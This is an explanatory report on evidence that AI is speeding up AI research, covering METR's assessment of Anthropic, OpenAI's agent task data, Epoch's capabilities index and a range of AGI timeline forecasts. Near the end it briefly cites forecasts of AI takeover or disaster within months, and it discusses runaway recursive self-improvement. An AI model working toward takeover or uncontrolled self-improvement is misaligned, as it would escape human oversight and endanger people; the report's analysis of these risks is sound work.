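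METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. For any budget above about $3,300, spending the money on people would have produced more improvement than spending it on even the best model. The contest is small, volunteers had already found many of the available gains, and the makers of the two best models have since released stronger ones. But the contest requires finding new ways to train a model faster, as the loop does.

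In August 2026 METR also checked whether the rate of discoveries had risen in several fields. Human Progress reports that it had risen sharply for security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for optimisations such as faster algorithms. METR's check came before that autumn's mathematical results, and companies may keep their best optimisations secret.

### A capabilities index

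A single benchmark can't show for long whether AI progress is speeding up, because models eventually score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using at least four benchmarks for each model. The method estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

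The best score on this index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Even steady gains require rapidly growing inputs. Companies multiply their computing power every year, and Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If AI began to contribute a great deal to research, the score should rise faster each year, and Epoch AI proposes watching for that acceleration.

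But progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when models could do very little research, and links it to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Whether an acceleration appears also depends on the choice of tests. WeirdML V2 was one of four measures Epoch AI checked, and it showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models for those conditions.

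### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently successive models used computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

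Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more widely under other methods. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

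Outsiders could not have found this from released models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI and stresses that this number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2.

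METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out the main alternative explanation. It is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster, and steady growth doesn't explain an acceleration because the old pace already benefited from it. The interviews were also consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that lacked Claude, and better data or a new training method could have arrived at about the same time as better AI assistance. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. So the evidence that Anthropic sped up is considerably stronger than the evidence for the 80%.

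The index could also mislead in either direction. It consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is hard to check. Anthropic's pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate may prove too low if AI continues to take over more kinds of research.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going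 faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host. Anthropic had said in a public risk report in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR saw a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR's team did not fully agree about the evidence,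 and several interpretations remained plausible.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for another model, Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up one person doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. The 12-fold figure might even be compatible with the lower estimate above. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work, the formula above gives an overall gain of 1.85.

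Such numbers are also hard to interpret. The announcement of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, gave a figure of about four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* describes one natural meaning, that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey earlier in the year for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

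Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it doesn't directly measure research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a securities filing that October, the company put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level, though nobody at Anthropic or METR thinks research is going 45 times as fast.

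Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase is evidence of higher productivity. When code takes less effort to write, researchers do more of the work that needs code, so they gain more than they would by doing the same mix of work faster. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. This holds only if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

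The strongest reason to doubt self-reports is an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Since they were wrong even about the direction of the effect, a poll in which people say they work 12 times as fast could be very wrong.

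The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. Its participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their own projects so well that AI had less to add. METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025. Programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more).

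Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) thought the true gain was probably larger because of who and what had dropped out of the experiment. A programmer who depends on AI has good reason to refuse a study that forbids it half the time, or to hold back the tasks on which it helps most. The people and tasks that remain are those for which AI matters least. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because it is difficult to take AI away at random from people who won't work without it. METR therefore decided to change the design.

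### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about the work its researchers hand over to AI. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in its research organisation worked. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

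A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
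| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These tasks come from real work at an AI company, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark, but the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The rise exaggerates the agents' improvement if researchers learned what agents do well and gave them more of it, but understates it if researchers grew more ambitious as the models got better. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in the mix of tasks may account for part of the rise.

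Agents contribute least to deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in OpenAI's September data. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained that agents had weak judgement, planned experiments poorly and produced work that looked finished but contained mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

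OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but had only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only a handful of recollections, but if judgement is a bottleneck, we would expect AI contributions to core ideas to be an early sign of it easing.

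Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue against expecting superintelligence soon. Real research is messier than benchmarks, and the length of task that agents could complete reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. This criticism applies to forecasts that treat success on a benchmark as success at work. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, since an agent that fails at half of its tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot.

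In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

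The 26% deserves less weight than that. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and "led" could cover anything from choosing a research question to carrying out a long list of instructions. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. People also tend to hand over the easiest work first, so the second quarter of the research may take longer to hand over than the first.

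### The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's index figures suggest a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. On its internal version of Epoch's index, the leading models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's figure for the industry since late 2024 is 14. The ratio is

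16.4 / 14 ≈ 1.17,

or 17% faster, against 90% faster at Anthropic.

The two ratios measure different things, however. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. The other ratio compares OpenAI's number with an industry average over a period that already includes most of the months in question, so any recent acceleration raises both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry gained 16.4 points a year in the second half of Epoch's period and averaged 14 over the whole period. It would then have gained 11.6 a year in the first half, and the later pace would be about 1.4 times the earlier one. But Epoch's data look like a straight line, which is evidence against so large a change.

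Epoch's scores for individual models allow a rougher but fairer comparison because they put both companies' models on the same scale. The table shows the average gain between pairs of each company's models.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12.9 |
| Anthropic, later | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22.4 |
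| OpenAI, earlier | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (126.0) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 15.7 |
| OpenAI, later | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 16.5 |

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of about 1.7, which supports METR's finding without relying on Anthropic's own index or its unreleased models. OpenAI's pace hardly changed. The two differ partly because Anthropic started from a slower pace, as METR suspected. OpenAI had reasoning models about five months before Anthropic, so more of the benefit from those models falls in OpenAI's earlier period.

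These ratios are sensitive to small changes, because each score is uncertain by about three points either way and the result depends on which models begin and end the comparison. OpenAI shows almost no acceleration if its later period starts with GPT-5 in August 2025. If that period starts with GPT-5 Pro in October instead, its pace goes from 14.3 to 21.1 points a year, a factor of about 1.5.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the tests, since Anthropic chose those in its own index, and a company's models may improve fastest on the skills it cares about most. Spending may also contribute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That helps explain why Anthropic caught up, but it explains an acceleration only if the growth itself sped up, and METR is confident that this did not happen with Anthropic's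 training. Anthropic may also be benefiting more from using AI in its research. The published evidence can't separate these explanations.

### OpenAI's pre-training record

On 22 November OpenAI released another measure, the pre-training loss of its base models going back several years. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*probability*) for the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 0.76 means the model gives the right token a typical probability of e^−0.76, or about 47%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

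Small falls in loss like this one can accompany large changes in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, so the loss should fall more and more slowly if a company increases its computing power steadily.

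The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier progress it is compared with was so slow. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pre-training than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning. The sample of unseen text was also small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Another measure of progress changed much less, with the same company's index figure rising by only 17% relative to Epoch's.

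The record doesn't show why the loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, early in 2026. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. They first credited Codex with some of the core ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra. AI may well have helped people test their ideas faster before then, but its own ideas probably did not start the acceleration.

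### Whether the loop could run away

A doubled pace is not yet a runaway loop. For the loop to run away, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easy improvements have gone. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step of the same size takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, the steps take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and however many there are, the total never exceeds

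12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Physical limits would eventually end the series, but a lot could happen in those five years. If *r* is 1, there is one step a year indefinitely. If *r* is 1.1, progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the research.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a single observation. An increase from one year's worth of progress per year to two is equally consistent with the early stages of runaway acceleration and with a one-time gain from good coding agents, after which the pace stays at two. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes how much the pace changed, not whether it is still rising. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need several more generations of models, which would arrive quickly at a doubled pace.

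An AI company could measure more directly how much AI contributes by taking agents away from randomly chosen research teams, but the teams would be reluctant to lose them. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Teams also share code and compete for chips, so a team with agents might get ahead partly by using chips that other teams needed, and the experiment could miss a bottleneck that limits the whole company.

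A more useful test would track models rather than people and measure whether each model contributes more to building its successor than the previous one did, with computing power held constant. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have much of the data needed for this, but outsiders don't. METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power, experiments and data that would block further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. Many people shortened their forecasts after reading this. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

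## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and how earlier ones did

When METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, many forecasters responded within days by predicting that AGI would arrive sooner. How much they changed their dates depended a good deal on how they had made their previous forecasts.

Forecasters of AGI ask experts, weigh the arguments and use their judgement, or extrapolate something measurable, such as revenue, computing power or test scores, until it reaches a level they take to mean AGI. The crudest extrapolation uses revenue. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031, but every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually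 levelled off.

An extrapolation can go wrong because the trend changes, or because the forecaster misjudges how far the trend must continue to reach AGI. That distance is usually harder to estimate, since nobody has ever measured an AGI.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the measure that forecasters have used most. METR collects software tasks of very different lengths and works out how long each would take a skilled person. It then has an AI model attempt them all and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, which the model might finish in ten minutes.

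The success rate that matters depends on the job. A programmer who can easily test the result and try again may accept a model that fails half the time, but a hospital pharmacist would not.

By Naam's account, the time horizon at 80% success grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The analysis forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and couldn't keep multiplying it once it took up a large share of their computing power. Commenters on the analysis noticed that the newest models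 had jumped ahead of the earlier trend at 50% success but stayed close to it at 80%. Part of the jump may therefore be noise.

The horizon also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research estimated that it was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check, and two to three times shorter on the internal work of AI companies. In the same post, it forecast that at the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years or even decades on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, while the 90% horizon on those tasks would be hours or days. Any statement of a model's time horizon therefore needs to specify the tasks and the success rate.

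### Nine minutes at Google

Naam has tried to quantify how much harder messy real research is for agents than benchmarks are. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often agents succeed at the tasks their staff give them. From these data, Naam calculates that the agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The METR horizons estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times Naam's figures.

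Part of the gap arises because METR measures task lengths by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as two and a half hours might take the OpenAI researcher who hands it over 15 minutes. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to 3.3, which is less than two doublings.

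The 80% threshold may explain some of the rest. In October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If they succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, as we'd expect if many failures have little to do with length. An agent that misunderstands one request in six will have a very short 80% horizon, even if it can do a day's work whenever it understands the request.

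If the gap stayed constant, even a hundredfold gap would delay a forecast by only about two years, since it is less than seven doublings at 3.5 months each. But Naam also claims that the gap is growing, given how slowly OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened between June and October. This is the more damaging part of the objection, though it rests on a few months of data from one company. If horizons lengthen that slowly for another year at several companies, extrapolating METR's trend to get a date for automated research will look like a mistake.

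### From time horizons to a date

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues built, is the most detailed attempt to turn such trends into dates. In the version they released in December 2025, it worked in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need.
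2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Automated coding speeds this up, but a limited supply of chips for experiments holds it back. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it becomes superintelligent within months. In others the process fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

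For a simplified estimate of the coding stage, suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 500 times the four-hour horizon of early 2026, or about nine doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach it in early 2029, and at five and a half months, in early 2030. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would add less than two doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. If the doubling time stays constant, the date therefore depends more on how long each doubling takes than on the horizon required.

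The full model allows the trend to speed up or slow down. The horizon depends on "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Growth in effective compute slows if companies run short of chips, money or electricity, and speeds up as AI does more of the research. Each doubling of the horizon may also need less effective compute than the last. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The program runs many simulations with different values for these quantities. Some of the values come from data, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the others as intuitive guesses.

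The last stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, the feedback loop keeps accelerating progress even without extra chips. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The model's step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough, by its makers' own description.

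### Twenty months of revisions

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. The year in the title was closer to the group's mode, the single most likely year, than to its median, though many readers took it for the median. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved later, to 2028, and the others' medians were later still.

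| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher: later than Kokotajlo's |
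| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

The milestone in the last two rows is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so the change since April is bigger than the difference in years shows.

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from a change in the group's modelling. The group had decided that partly automated research would speed up progress less than it had assumed, which moved the model's date for fully automated coding three to five years later. AI progress had not fallen short of expectations by nearly that much. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in newspaper coverage of the change.

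By April 2026 the evidence had changed too, with METR's data showing time horizons doubling faster and sales of coding agents growing rapidly. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies were then twice as fast as they would be without AI, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, and that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the gain a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Uplift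 has a fairly natural endpoint, which a time horizon lacks, but measuring it depends heavily on programmers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

Three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. The ratio is about 1.7 if the pace was 2 with AI's help and would have been 1.2 without it. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. The whole group now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

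They reached the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
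| Run the full model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic and several start from METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, which METR thinks is possible, most of the dates would shift in the same direction.

The last method is also odd because its model assigned its own starting point a probability of less than 4%. The model is probably wrong somewhere, and the few simulations that match the present may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not settle on an explanation. When they also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

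METR also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR examined progress towards automating AI research, but people who expect AGI late usually have doubts about the stage after that. They think AI will still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. For example, an AI could be the world's best designer of neural networks and still have no good record of how experienced managers rescue a failing factory. METR's report contains no evidence either way about the need for such data, so it can justify an earlier date for a Superhuman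 AI Researcher without justifying an equally early one for AGI.

Tadepalli also suspects that computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. METR had found that Anthropic's computing power for *training* did not start growing faster, but a company can also spend more on small trial runs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7, and the feedback loop to extrapolate is weaker.

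### Asking the researchers

A survey can include many more people than a modelling team, but most of them have not thought hard about the question. The clearest example is still AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better than people and 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation* better. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Answers also depended on whether the survey gave researchers a year and asked for a probability, or gave them a probability and asked for a year. Someone with a settled forecast would answer all of these questions consistently, so the inconsistencies suggest that many respondents were making up an answer on the spot.

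In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American association of AI researchers, published a survey that asked about methods instead. It had 475 participants, according to The Decoder. Over three-quarters thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. This isn't a forecast of a date, though people often quote it as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher could agree with the statement and still expect new ideas to produce AGI by 2030. It is also hard to say whether the methods behind the models of late 2026 are the "current approaches" of early 2025.

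A more recent survey shows that the two beliefs easily go together. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of a group of AI researchers wanted companies to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI. The survey appears to be one that the website Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

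| When will AGI exist? | Share |
|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

About two-thirds of the respondents thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, yet 52.4% said that it would require a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

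The median answer in the Cybernews survey, three to five years, is far earlier than the 2047 forecast from three years before. The difference isn't a good measure of how much researchers have changed their minds, because the Cybernews definition is much easier to meet and the 103 people who chose to answer a website's questions may not resemble the field as a whole. A fifth of them thought AGI was already here, which nobody could say if AGI meant machines that beat people at every task.

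The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about particular results, such as a benchmark score at the end of a given year. This is more useful than asking when AGI will arrive, because the results are known soon enough to check the forecasts.

### The present spread

Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In November he announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Later that month he published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil defended a later date.

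| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
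| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's forecast is 2040, but it includes a one-in-five chance of something much more abrupt within about two years. Somebody who hears only the date may conclude that there is plenty of time. Erdil and the AI Futures Project differ by a large margin, which matters for policy, but both think AGI could come soon.

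Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. Some of the most alarming recent forecasts, such as Paul Christiano's, concern a disaster or takeover within months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus, even among people who worry about AI takeover, is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

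Longer forecasts were common among leading engineers only a year ago. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reports that when asked what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work".

Company leaders have made the boldest claims, often without naming a milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). No event could prove such a remark wrong, so it has little value as a forecast. Anthropic deserves more credit for predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define what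 would count as the prediction coming true, and judged that unlikely.

Some academics distrust all AI executives' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher quoted by Fortune, points out that the companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". This is a good reason not to take a chief executive's word for a date, but the date could still be right, and people with no stake in the companies now give similar ones.

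### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AGI start from an estimate of how many operations a second the brain performs. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, but Moravec's first date was wrong, and it is too early to know whether the others are right. They look good because they agree with many current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

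Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report refined the method by estimating how much computing power it would take to *train* something like a human brain, rather than to run one, and by allowing for algorithms to become more efficient. Its median forecast was 2050. Davidson later added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson's model had assumed. With the newer data, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

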